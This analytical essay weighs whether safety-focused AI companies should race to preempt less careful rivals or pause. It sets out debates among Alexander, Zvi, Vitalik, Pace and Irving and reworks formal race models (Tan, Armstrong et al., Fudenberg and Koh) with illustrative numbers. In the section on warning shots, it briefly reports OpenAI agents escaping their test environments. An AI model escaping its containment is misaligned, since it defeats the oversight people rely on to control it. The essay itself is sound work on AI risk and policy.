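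Plan C, the fallback if the race continues, depends on the leading companies being "alignment-pilled", Alexander's term for taking the alignment problem seriously. These companies agree to pause for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that isn't. They "burn the lead" on alignment research and, at the last moment, release what they hope is an aligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. If nobody can stop the race, Alexander says, that lead is all the time they have to prepare. It might be six months for one company, or two months shared by two.

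The companies wait until the end so that they can do alignment research with nearly superintelligent AI systems. A month's work with such systems might achieve far more than a month's work now. But the companies would have to trust the systems enough to use their results before alignment was solved.

This definition does not specify how the careful companies get their lead. Alexander says Plan C benefits from having them as far ahead as possible. They could extend their lead by working faster, or a government could slow their rivals, for example by restricting chip sales. Vitalik summarizes the plan as the companies racing to widen their lead, and only that version is benevolent preemption. A company could carry out the rest of Plan C at its normal pace while export controls slowed its rivals.

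Alexander calls Plan C dangerous and says the companies would have to get many subtle points right, but he finds it hard to think of anything better once the chance of a global pause has gone. Until about 2023, he says, most people thought a pause was unlikely, and this was the conventional view in AI safety. He thinks the community was right to put more effort into Plan A after ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI, but that it has now gone too far. He also thinks newer members do not know that Plan C was once a serious option.

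He argues against SURA, the call to stop unilaterally, which he describes as three duties. Safety-minded companies must stop, regardless of what they expect their rivals to do. Safety-minded employees must quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors. A safety-minded country must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to continue.

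Alexander objects that all this would damage the fallback. Plan C works only if careful companies are well ahead, are willing to use their lead to slow down at the critical moment, and have good alignment teams to use the time. A company that stops gives up its lead. If its most worried employees leave, fewer people remain to insist on slowing down, and fewer of those who remain will know what to do with the time. He thinks the benefit would be at best a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause. Irving replies that Alexander is attacking a weak version of the unilateral pause, and Zvi expects that reasonable forms of SURA would help even Plan C.

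In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Alexander gave a really good version of the plan a better than 90% chance of working. He started from his overall estimate of a 25% chance of doom and took a little less than half of it, because a really good version would require a much better world than he expects. (Half of 25% is 12.5%, so the figures only roughly agree.) The 90% figure is therefore much less useful for judging the plan as real companies would probably carry it out. It may also depend on his view of alignment. Zvi, who strongly disagrees with that view, says Alexander believes that AI models inherit virtue because they learn to imitate people.

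### When entering the race lowers the risk

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that one company is certain to build the first dangerous system, and that this carries a 30% chance of catastrophe. A safer company then enters the race. It has a 40% chance of winning, and if it wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15%.

The total risk is now 6 points (40% of 15) plus 18 points (60% of 30), or 24%. The entrant has reduced it from 30%, although it will probably lose the race.

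But its entry may also make everyone hurry. Suppose this adds 6 percentage points to the risk, whoever wins. The entrant's system now has a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its rival's has a 36% chance. If the entrant has a 40% chance of winning, the total risk is 40% of 21% plus 60% of 36%, or 30%. That is the same as before the safer company entered, even though its system is still 15 points safer than its rival's.

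In general:

Benefit of entering = (entrant's chance of winning × safety gap) − risk added by hurrying

In the illustration, the entrant has a 40% chance of winning and the safety gap is 15 points, so entry lowers the risk by 6 points if nobody hurries. That benefit disappears if hurrying adds 6 points of risk. If hurrying adds only 3 points, an entrant with the same safety gap breaks even at a 20% chance of winning. For a company already in the race that is deciding whether to speed up, the calculation uses the increase in its chance of winning, not the total.

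The table varies the illustration.

| Case | Entrant's chance of winning | Risk if entrant wins | Risk if rival wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 0% | Does not apply | 30% | 30% |
| Safer company enters, nobody hurries | 40% | 15% | 30% | 24% |
| Safer company enters, everyone hurries | 40% | 21% | 36% | 30% |
| Entrant is less safe than it believed, nobody hurries | 40% | 25% | 30% | 28% |
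| Entrant is less safe than it believed, everyone hurries | 40% | 31% | 36% | 34% |
| Entrant persuades its rival to take more care, nobody hurries | 40% | 15% | 25% | 21% |

An entrant that underestimates its own risk can increase the total risk without noticing. If everyone hurries, an entrant that believes its risk is 15% when it is actually 25% expects to leave the total unchanged, but raises it to 34%.

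Influencing rivals can do more good than the entrant's chance of winning would suggest. In the last row, the rival's risk falls by 5 points, which lowers the total risk by 3 points more than the entrant's own safety would alone, even though the safety gap is smaller. In the formula, this reduction offsets the risk added by hurrying, so the last term should include every effect of the entry on how carefully rivals work, including the effect of research the entrant publishes. If the entrant uses a lead to work on safety, it lowers its own risk and so widens the gap.

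Each term depends on a factual question that the two sides dispute. The safety gap depends on whether the entrant really is safer, and it will be smaller than promised if the entrant keeps a lead but does not use it to work on safety. The risk added by hurrying depends on how rivals respond, since they may speed up, carry on as before or copy the entrant's precautions. The chance of winning depends on whether the entrant can keep a lead until the first dangerous system arrives.

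The same arithmetic shows that Alexander and the supporters of SURA disagree about how much the safer company would raise the chance of a global pause by stopping. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, under which the risk of catastrophe would be 5%. If the safer company stays in the race and nobody hurries, the overall risk is 10% of 5% plus 90% of 24%, or 22.1%. If it stops and this persuades nobody, the risk without a pause goes back to 30%, and the overall risk is 27.5%. To make up the difference, stopping would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to about 32%.

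Alexander doesn't expect one company's example to have nearly that much influence. But suppose the company's presence makes everyone hurry, adding the full 6 percentage points to the risk. The risk without a global pause is then 30% whether the company stays or leaves. Stopping would not increase that risk, so even a slightly better chance of a pause would justify it. People who agree with Alexander that stopping unilaterally is a poor way to persuade others can therefore still reject his conclusion if they think the careful companies are speeding up the race.

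### "Someone else would do it"

Many people object to this reasoning on moral grounds. Selling a gun to a murderer is wrong even if another dealer would have sold him one. Zvi rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, and he sees it in Alexander's comparison between working on dangerous AI and paying to use it.

The objection succeeds against the simplest form of the excuse, that someone else would do exactly the same harm. If so, refusing will not help the victims, but that is no reason to take part. An actor that is no safer than its rivals has only this excuse.

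A benevolent preemptor also claims that its rival would build advanced AI less safely and that everyone alive would bear the consequences. In the illustration, its entry lowers the risk by 6 percentage points if nobody hurries. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, that means 480 million fewer deaths on average. The gun dealer can refuse with a clear conscience because the victim is no worse off, but a safer company that refuses to build leaves everyone in more danger and has to weigh that in deciding whether to stay out.

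This reply shows that "someone else would do it" can be part of a good argument, but it doesn't show that the company is innocent. Of the 24 points of risk that remain in the illustration, 6 come from the entrant's own system. In those cases the safer company causes the catastrophe, and most of the people it harms never agreed to the risk. Someone who thinks we are more responsible for what we do than for what we fail to prevent could accept the arithmetic and still refuse to build the system.

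Alexander and his critics have argued about this mainly through analogies. In a reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not ask their candidates to drop out if that ensured a Republican victory. He hates war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but would not want one to do so while its enemies kept theirs. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it so as not to leave it to bad people.

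Pace answers with two analogies of his own. In the first, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In the second, one country is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction and seize power, so another country starts building as many in order to make the threat first. Pace asks whether a government that had foiled the cartels or the first country should then reward those who tried to preempt them or stop them as well.

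Pace's examples are closer to the AI race in one important respect. The armed citizens and the third country create the danger they say they are guarding against, and so does a company that builds advanced AI to preempt its rivals. Neither a vote for the Democrats nor Ukraine's army can kill everyone. Nuclear weapons could, but a country that keeps them for deterrence hopes never to fire them, whereas a company has to build advanced AI to be first.

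But Pace also assumes that the first offender has already failed and that the government can deal with the second. Alexander recommends Plan C only when nobody has been able to stop the race. If the cartels were about to take the capital and the army could not hold them off, it would be much harder to say whether to help the citizens' militia.

In Pace's last example, an employee works for a company that used to do AI safety while another company built a doomsday device. The employer now decides to build one too, arguing that its people are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety". Pace asks whether the employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies. Real employees face a similar decision, but Pace assumes that the safety gap between the companies is small. Someone who thought their company would halve the chance of extinction might reasonably answer differently.

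Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years working on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, faced roughly this choice before announcing in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help shape Claude's character. He took the job because he thought he could do useful work there, even though he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or higher. He believed no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He also thought Anthropic was subject to the pressures of the race, and that neither it nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

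## The argument that everyone reasoning this way raises total risk

If a company can justify hurrying by pointing to a careless rival, the rival can make the same argument about the company. Each speeds up in response to the other, so whoever finishes first has had less time to make its system safe. This raises the total risk, even though each thinks that hurrying lowers it.

Tan states this argument mathematically. He starts with a race between two equally safe actors, then supposes that each believes it is the safer one.

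### What first and second place are worth

Two actors compete to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader, the other is the follower, and the game ends there. The payoffs use five quantities:

- V is the value of an AGI that works as intended.
- I is what the leader pays to deploy it.
- S is the follower's share of V, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (all of it).
- D is the loss each actor suffers in a catastrophe, in the same units as V and I.
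- π is the probability that the system is aligned, so the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − π.

Leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The leader pays for deployment and, if the system is aligned, keeps most of its value, while the follower gets the rest without paying anything. Both suffer the same loss if the system is misaligned. With S = 0, which is roughly what Tan assumes, the follower can only lose.

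Suppose V is 2, I is 1, D is 10 and π is 0.9. The leader expects to gain 1.8 from the system but lose 1 from the risk of catastrophe and 1 from deployment, for a net of −0.2. The follower expects −1. Both lose on average, but the leader loses less, so each actor would rather lead.

If the catastrophe is ten times worse, so that D is 100, the leader expects −9.2 and the follower −10. Leading is still better by 0.8, because the extra loss falls on both. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes the term (1 − π)D and leaves πV − I, so an actor prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π. This value, the preemption threshold, is 1.11 in the example however large D is.

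An actor with no rival would set a higher bar. It would deploy only if the system were worth more than the deployment cost and the expected loss together, which here means a V above 2.22. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because actors in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region widens as D grows, since the upper threshold rises and the lower one stays where it is. (His proof subtracts the two in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.)

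The cancellation occurs because both payoffs describe a world in which somebody deploys now. If nobody did, each actor would get 0, which is better than −0.2 or −1, but neither can bring that about alone because Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default. In his model, the size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect the choice between first and second place, though it would affect a choice between deploying and not deploying if the actors had one.

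### Adding the belief that one is safer

In the second version of the model, the actor thinks its own system would be aligned with probability π_self and its rival's with the lower probability π_rival. The catastrophe terms no longer cancel, because the actor expects a smaller loss if it leads. With no share for the loser, its advantage from leading is:

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is the saviour premium, which is the believed safety gap multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe. It lowers the preemption threshold to:

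(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

If I = 1, D = 10, π_self = 0.9 and π_rival = 0.8, the premium is 10 × 0.1 = 1. This covers the whole cost of deployment, so the threshold falls from 1.11 to 0, and the actor would be willing to deploy an AGI worth nothing to it. It would pay 1 to deploy and expect to lose another 1 from catastrophe, for a total of 2, which is also what it would expect to lose if it let the rival deploy.

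Tan compares this with a "social planner", an imaginary person who chooses for both actors and counts the losses of both. The planner deploys only when V exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, or 3.33 in the example. The table shows how the thresholds change with D when the other numbers stay the same.

| Loss to each actor (D) | Rival equally safe | Actor thinks itself safer | No rival | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
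| 5 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.67 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0 | 2.22 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 1.11 | −1.11 | 3.33 | 5.56 |

As the catastrophe gets worse, the planner and the actor without a rival become more cautious, while the actor that thinks it is safer than its rival becomes less cautious. When D is 20, that actor would deploy a system even if owning it made the actor worse off.

The actor most worried about catastrophe therefore has the most reason to hurry, if it also believes in the safety gap. Worry alone has no such effect (second column). But because the premium is the product of worry and the gap, an actor that is worried enough needs to believe in only a tiny gap. If D is 1,000, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to bring the threshold to 0. A founder who thinks extinction is at stake could justify racing by claiming to be very slightly more careful than the competition.

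Tan also uses the formula to predict how actors would respond to a "warning shot", an AI disaster bad enough to frighten people but not to end civilization. They would raise their estimate of D, so those who thought themselves safer would speed up. He expects a warning shot to slow the race only if it leads governments or the actors to change the payoffs.

A disaster could also change people's estimates of π. A company whose own system caused the accident might lose confidence in its methods. If D doubled from 10 to 20 while the believed gap shrank from 10 points to 2, the premium would fall from 1 to 0.4. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman and Musk supported him. Tan cites all three as benevolent preemptors. Their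 public support for a slowdown is not what Tan's formula would predict, though supporting one is much easier than carrying it out.

### Does the total risk rise?

Tan concludes that the saviour premium speeds up the race and raises the overall risk of catastrophe. He relates this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic of several actors decides for everyone. But he asserts the rise in total risk more than he derives it. His thresholds show whether an actor would rather lead or follow at a given moment, with given probabilities of alignment, not when that moment comes. He leaves the best time to deploy for later research.

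If AGI becomes more valuable as the technology improves, an actor with a lower value threshold for deployment will deploy earlier, after less safety research.

Without that step, the model can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the safety gap is real and somebody will deploy on the same day whatever happens. In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the rival goes first and 10% if the safer actor does. The safer actor halves everyone's risk by going first, so the planner would want it to. Total risk rises only if deployment comes earlier, or if the actor that believes it is safer is actually the more dangerous one.

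Tan allows that the gap might be real. He mentions an extension of the model in which actors choose how much to spend on safety research, and says preliminary analysis suggests they would end up with different chances of alignment. An actor that spent more would then be right to think itself safer.

His model does include a learning curve that connects safety with time:

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

The chance of catastrophe is e^(−λτ), where τ is the number of years of safety research before deployment and λ is the speed at which the actor learns to make its system safe. Each year of research therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, about 14% if λ is 0.15 a year.

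This example uses the curve to show how a race between two well-meaning actors could raise the risk. The numbers are invented and are not Tan's. Both actors have a true λ of 0.15. Each estimates its rival's λ correctly but believes its own is 0.3. Neither cares who gets the prize, and both plan to deploy in year 6.

At that point either system would carry a 41% risk of catastrophe. Each actor estimates its rival's risk correctly but puts its own at 17%, so it wants to go first. It doesn't want to give up much research time, so it moves its date to the day before its rival's. The rival also believes its own system is safer, so it moves to the day before that.

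They can keep moving the deployment date earlier, as two shops might keep undercutting each other by a penny. When they reach year 4, each thinks its own system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 55% chance. By year 2 the figures are 55% and 74%. Each now thinks its own system is more dangerous than its rival's would have been in year 6, but waiting until then is no longer an option. The date stops moving only when it reaches the earliest one at which anybody can build the system. At every step, the actor that moved thought it was making the world safer, but if the earliest possible date is year 2, the true risk has risen from 41% to 74%.

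The cost of deployment might not stop them, because with I = 1 and D = 10, the saviour premium in year 2 is still 1.9, almost twice the cost.

Real companies could not adjust their schedules one day at a time, but larger jumps would have the same effect. Each actor would be willing to deploy as early as year 3, when it estimates its own risk at 41%, to stop its rival from deploying in year 6.

The example requires both actors to overrate themselves. If only one did, it would move the day before its rival, and the rival would have no reason to respond. If both judged themselves correctly, neither would expect to make the world safer by moving first, and two purely benevolent actors would wait. They would also stop if they could make an agreement that each trusted the other to keep.

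An actor can be right that it is safer than its rival and still raise the risk by racing. Suppose that one of the two does have a λ of 0.3. If it deploys just before its rival would have in year 6, it cuts the risk from 41% to 17%. If competition brings its deployment forward to year 2, the risk is 55%, which is worse than letting the less careful actor deploy in year 6. With these numbers, the safer actor lowers the risk only if it deploys after year 3. An actor that learns twice as fast as its rival can deploy in as little as half the time without raising the risk.

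### Racing by taking fewer precautions

The actors in that example speed up only by choosing an earlier date. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the technical report that preceded their 2016 article, had modelled a race in which teams gain speed by cutting precautions.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters a great deal and reducing safety gains a team relatively little.

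As in the 2016 version, a team with enmity e values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e. Cutting its precautions slightly improves its chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1.

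The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, because losing to a safe rival becomes easier to accept. Adding teams usually increases it. In a larger field, each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own cut in safety, but the cut raises its chance of winning by just as much. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

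Information raises the risk because it lets teams see when cutting corners would benefit them. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the top two teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions.

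A founder who starts a laboratory because the existing ones are careless adds a team to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 1 and no information, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 50% to 67%. They therefore show how competition can produce the kind of increase that Tan only asserts. But the added team in their model is inherently no safer than the others, and it cuts its precautions as they do. A team that kept to full safety would cause no harm if it won, but it would win less often.

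In their model, teams with an enmity of 0 take full precautions, so a race among purely benevolent teams is perfectly safe. But this result is for teams that judge one another's safety correctly. If a team with enmity e thinks that its own safety is s and a rival's is r, winning is worth s − (1 − e)r more to it than losing. When e is 0, this is s − r, the safety gap the team believes exists. Mistrust lowers the team's estimate of r and widens that gap, so it can lead the team to cut corners just as enmity does.

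A worse disaster makes teams in this model more careful but has the opposite effect on Tan's saviour. Enmity measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster. If the disaster becomes twice as bad and the rival's success stays the same, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.5, and the risk for two uninformed teams drops from 50% to 0. The teams respond to the size of the disaster because they choose how much danger to add, whereas in Tan's payoffs the danger is the same whichever equally safe actor deploys.

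The effect of a large lead gives some support to people who want a careful company well ahead. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), an unfinished student draft, combines the same kind of race with a model of economic growth. If the leader is far enough ahead, it can choose the level of risk that a planner would choose and still win. In one of Currie's examples, this takes a lead of at least 3.6 units, and halving that lead cuts the chance of survival from about 67% to 25%. He admits that the units have no clear real-world meaning. In both models, the lead also exists from the start, so neither includes the risk that a company might create while racing to get one.

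### When a shared danger makes restraint stable

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that two countries can hold back if they think the shared danger is large enough. In their model, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to reducing risk. The model assumes that one of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x of being first, where x is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c.

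Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. A country can then expect the following payoffs.

| Its own choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 4 − c |
| Accelerate | 8 − c | 6 − c |

If c is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. Both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, a country whose rival keeps to the baseline gets 6 by doing the same and only 5 by accelerating, so neither has a reason to break away. In general, mutual restraint is stable when c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from getting a head start.

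Mutual acceleration is stable too, even when c is 3. If the rival accelerates, a country gets 3 by accelerating and 1 by holding back. The shared loss cancels in that comparison, as D does for Tan, however large it is. It does not cancel if the rival holds back, because accelerating then creates a danger that was not there before. The cancellation effect therefore applies only to actors who expect the race to go on whatever they do.

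Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game in which AGI may arrive in each round, and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint can then survive even when c is only 1, if it earns more than breaking away while the countries wait. It has to earn about 0.11 more per round when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 1 more when the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as people come to think AGI is close.

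Both countries in this model see the same risks, so neither thinks itself safer. The shared cost applies whenever either country accelerates, even if the slower one wins, so the model excludes by assumption the benefit a benevolent preemptor hopes for. The model can be extended to let a country think itself safer. If c is really 3, but a country believes its own haste would cost only 1.5, it expects 6.5 from accelerating alone instead of 5. That is more than the 6 it gets from restraint, so it accelerates. An actor that thinks itself safer can therefore undo the cooperation that a large shared danger would otherwise support.

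Tan attributes the difference between the two results to timing. He says Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while his own actors are already in one. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because Fudenberg and Koh put two firms in the middle of a race and still find that they may slow down.

Those firms care only about profit and can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The danger can become greater the further that firm is beyond the threshold.

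The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race beyond the threshold. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the model's measure of the danger is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria. Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader whose rival never slows down would gain by slowing down for a while. The danger comes from the most advanced system, so there is none until the rival passes the threshold, and at this level of danger the safe interval is worth losing part of the lead.

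When Tan's actor waits, by contrast, its rival deploys at once, so waiting makes no one safer, even briefly. This assumption explains much of the disagreement between the models. If holding back delays or reduces the danger, a larger catastrophe gives an actor more reason to hold back. The size of the catastrophe stops mattering only if an equally dangerous system will arrive just as soon anyway.

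Fudenberg and Koh add that firms that cared about losses to society as well as their own profits would find it easier to slow down. Concern for others therefore does not speed up a race by itself, but it does in Tan's model because the actor also believes it is safer than its rival.

The models also differ on whether actors should know how far their rivals have got. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this knowledge raises the risk because each team makes a single, final choice about its precautions, and a team that sees a close rival cuts them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time. If they can hide their progress for long enough, one can build a lead before the other notices, which makes a joint slowdown impossible to sustain at moderate levels of danger.

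A winner-takes-all assumption does not by itself produce Tan's result either. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer mutual restraint but may race because it doubts the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sorts such contests by the gap in capability and the risk of catastrophe. In the world it labels "Preemption", a race is the only stable outcome, but once the risk exceeds a country's threshold, a pause becomes that country's best response. In another extension of the race game, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation.

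None of these models is a forecast, because nobody has measured the danger, the value of winning or rivals' likely responses well enough to know which model applies.

### Limits of the model

Tan acknowledges that the real race may have more than two players, but argues that this would not affect his main result, because the harm from a catastrophe still cancels out between any two of them. That may be true when all the players are equally safe, but having more of them complicates benevolent preemption. A company has to judge which particular rival would deploy next if it held back, and that rival might also be careful. A single reckless company among ten could give the other nine a reason to hurry, and most of them would then be preempting each other.

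The planner's threshold also depends on the number of actors. With five actors instead of two, and the same numbers as before, a planner who counted all their losses would wait until V reached 6.67. Also counting the losses of everyone outside the race would raise the threshold far more, so the gap between what the racers do and what would be best for the world is probably much wider than in the two-actor comparison.

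The assumption that the winner takes all is strong, and ordinary competitors would behave differently without it. If the loser kept a quarter of the prize, the threshold for two equally safe actors would double from 1.11 to 2.22, which is why Tan recommends sharing the prize as well as making unsafe deployment expensive. But the saviour's threshold in the example would still be 0, because the saviour premium already covers the whole cost of deployment. This actor would race even if there were no prize. One can pay a commercial rival to slow down, but an actor that really is racing to prevent a catastrophe wants evidence that its rival has become safer.

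Finally, the actors in Tan's model never revise their beliefs. Each continues to think it is safer, even though its rival is hurrying for the same stated reason. Two actors cannot each be safer than the other, so at least one must be wrong. An actor that recognized this would put some weight on the possibility that it was wrong itself. If it decided the gap was 2 points instead of 10, its threshold in the example would rise from 0 to 0.89, most of the way back to that of an ordinary competitor.

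## The case for holding back

An actor that doubts it is more careful than its rivals has less reason to hurry, but the people who want it to hold back disagree about what it should do. Some want it to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Geoffrey Irving wants it to stop for a limited time and start again if no rival stops too. Others argue that even a country that cared only about itself would do better not to race.

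### Stopping whatever others do

The simplest position is that people who think they are building something that might kill everyone should stop. Zvi starts from this position in his reply to Alexander and puts the burden of proof on anyone who continues.

Zvi does not treat this as an absolute rule, so most of his case is about consequences. As he summarizes Alexander, SURA makes sense only to someone who believes some combination of four things: that alignment is close to hopeless under Plan C, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause. Zvi finds the last two obviously true to some extent, and thinks people should argue about how much time racing uses up and how much resignations help. He is unsure about the first. He adds that SURA might be right even if all four beliefs were false, because the list is incomplete.

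He sees several ways for Plan C to fail. The methods might not work even in skilled hands, and he doubts that the laboratories would carry them out well. Alignment might require hitting a very precise target on the first attempt, as the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued. Even if a company solved alignment, people could still use the system in ways that proved fatal. These risks limit how much preemption can help. If a careful company would cause a catastrophe nine times in ten, it could be at most ten percentage points safer than even the most reckless rival.

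Zvi accepts what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope lies in getting through without one. He agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes. But he doesn't think each person or group has to, so some can work only for a pause while others prepare for not getting one.

Vitalik objects to the reasoning behind Plan C, drawing on Alexander's own essays from the 2010s. In one of them, Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric ones, which favour the good. Logical debate, at its best, is asymmetric because people who are right can produce better evidence. People who rely on symmetric weapons can win only by coincidence, even if their cause is good.

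Faster AI development is a symmetric weapon by this test, because chips train a model as quickly for a careless company as for a careful one. The argument for racing is symmetric too, since any company can believe it is the good one. Vitalik argues that if most conflicts were between sides with equally good reasons to think they were right, someone who showed their opponents no mercy would do as much harm as a selfish person, however sincere they were. He would rather people act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He says he has only medium confidence in his argument, and he thinks anyone more confident about where AI is going is crazy.

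In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander concedes that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause among themselves, but he rejects the idea that people should then press the better side to surrender.

Vitalik's test is to consider what would happen if everyone followed a rule. If every company followed the rule "stop", there would be no race. But the companies most likely to follow it are the ones already worried about the danger, and if only they stop, the others carry on without them. The rule "accelerate if you are the safest" could work if only the safest company followed it, but it fails when every company thinks it qualifies. Vitalik has good reason to worry about this rule, because accelerating also makes money, so many companies will find it easy to accept.

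### Who would lead if the careful stopped

The main objection to stopping alone, raised by Favaro and Clark, is that it could let the least cautious developers catch up. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, responds that this objection ignores most of what a pause might do, including its effect on governments. It gives the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back for several months. After the company revealed what Mythos could do, the head of Germany's federal office for information security called for a German AI safety institute, which the essay's author had not expected. Governments might take even more notice if a leading company stopped work altogether because of the danger.

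The example only partly supports this. Mythos was alarming because Anthropic had built it. Holding it back may have added to the alarm, but nobody can tell by how much. A government also gives up far less by setting up a safety institute than it would by restraining its own companies.

A better reply is that the lead would pass to the second-place company, which might be nearly as careful. In the earlier illustration, the safer company had a 40% chance of winning and a safety gap of 15 points, so its departure added 6 points to the risk, assuming its presence had not made others hurry. If the gap were only 3 points, its departure would add 1.2. If its presence had made others hurry, as Zvi thinks Anthropic's does, its departure might add no risk.

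Alexander also worried about losing careful employees. Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks many of them should leave. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, he said the laboratories already have so many safety researchers that one more achieves less there than in a government or a nonprofit. But he thought it would probably be bad if they all left at once. His advice is compatible with Alexander's fear of a mass departure, but not with telling each worried employee to stay.

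### Stopping to see who follows

Irving's plan is meant to spare a company most of what it would lose by stopping for good. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped capability research, which might mean only its frontier training runs or also the small experiments that lead to them. It writes its own definition of the pause, based on its own teams and projects, because this is much easier than negotiating one with other companies. It also says that it would like to work with other companies and countries to gradually strengthen the definition into one they could all adopt. The capability researchers move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

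A company that stopped for a few months would lose some of its lead but keep its staff and its existing models. In the earlier illustration, leaving for good was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a global pause from 10% to about 32%. If the safer company instead stops for a few months, and this lowers its chance of winning from 40% to 35%, the risk without a global pause rises only from 24% to 24.75%. The company's example then has to raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to only about 13%. Someone who doesn't believe the larger effect is possible might well believe in the smaller one.

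Irving also thinks the world economy could easily withstand a pause. He told Reed that people have barely begun learning to use existing models, so economic growth would continue, perhaps for as long as ten years, even if all new training stopped. He admitted there was a trade-off, since stronger models would do more things better. But he was talking about a general halt, and a company that stopped alone would have to sell its old models against its rivals' new ones.

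A pause would also make some safety methods practical. Irving mentioned algorithms that make a system two to ten times slower. A company in a close race could hardly accept that slowdown, but it might during a temporary pause.

Many people would prefer a promise to pause if others do. In *Special Report*, Shapira replays an exchange in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Irving complained to Reed that the heads of the laboratories want only measures that don't require them to act alone. He thought agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and political leaders, might be enough to slow development.

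Such a promise looks easier to get than a unilateral pause. Any company willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop alongside others, and some would stop only if others did. Irving replies that the promise requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and why, and that companies are bad at this.

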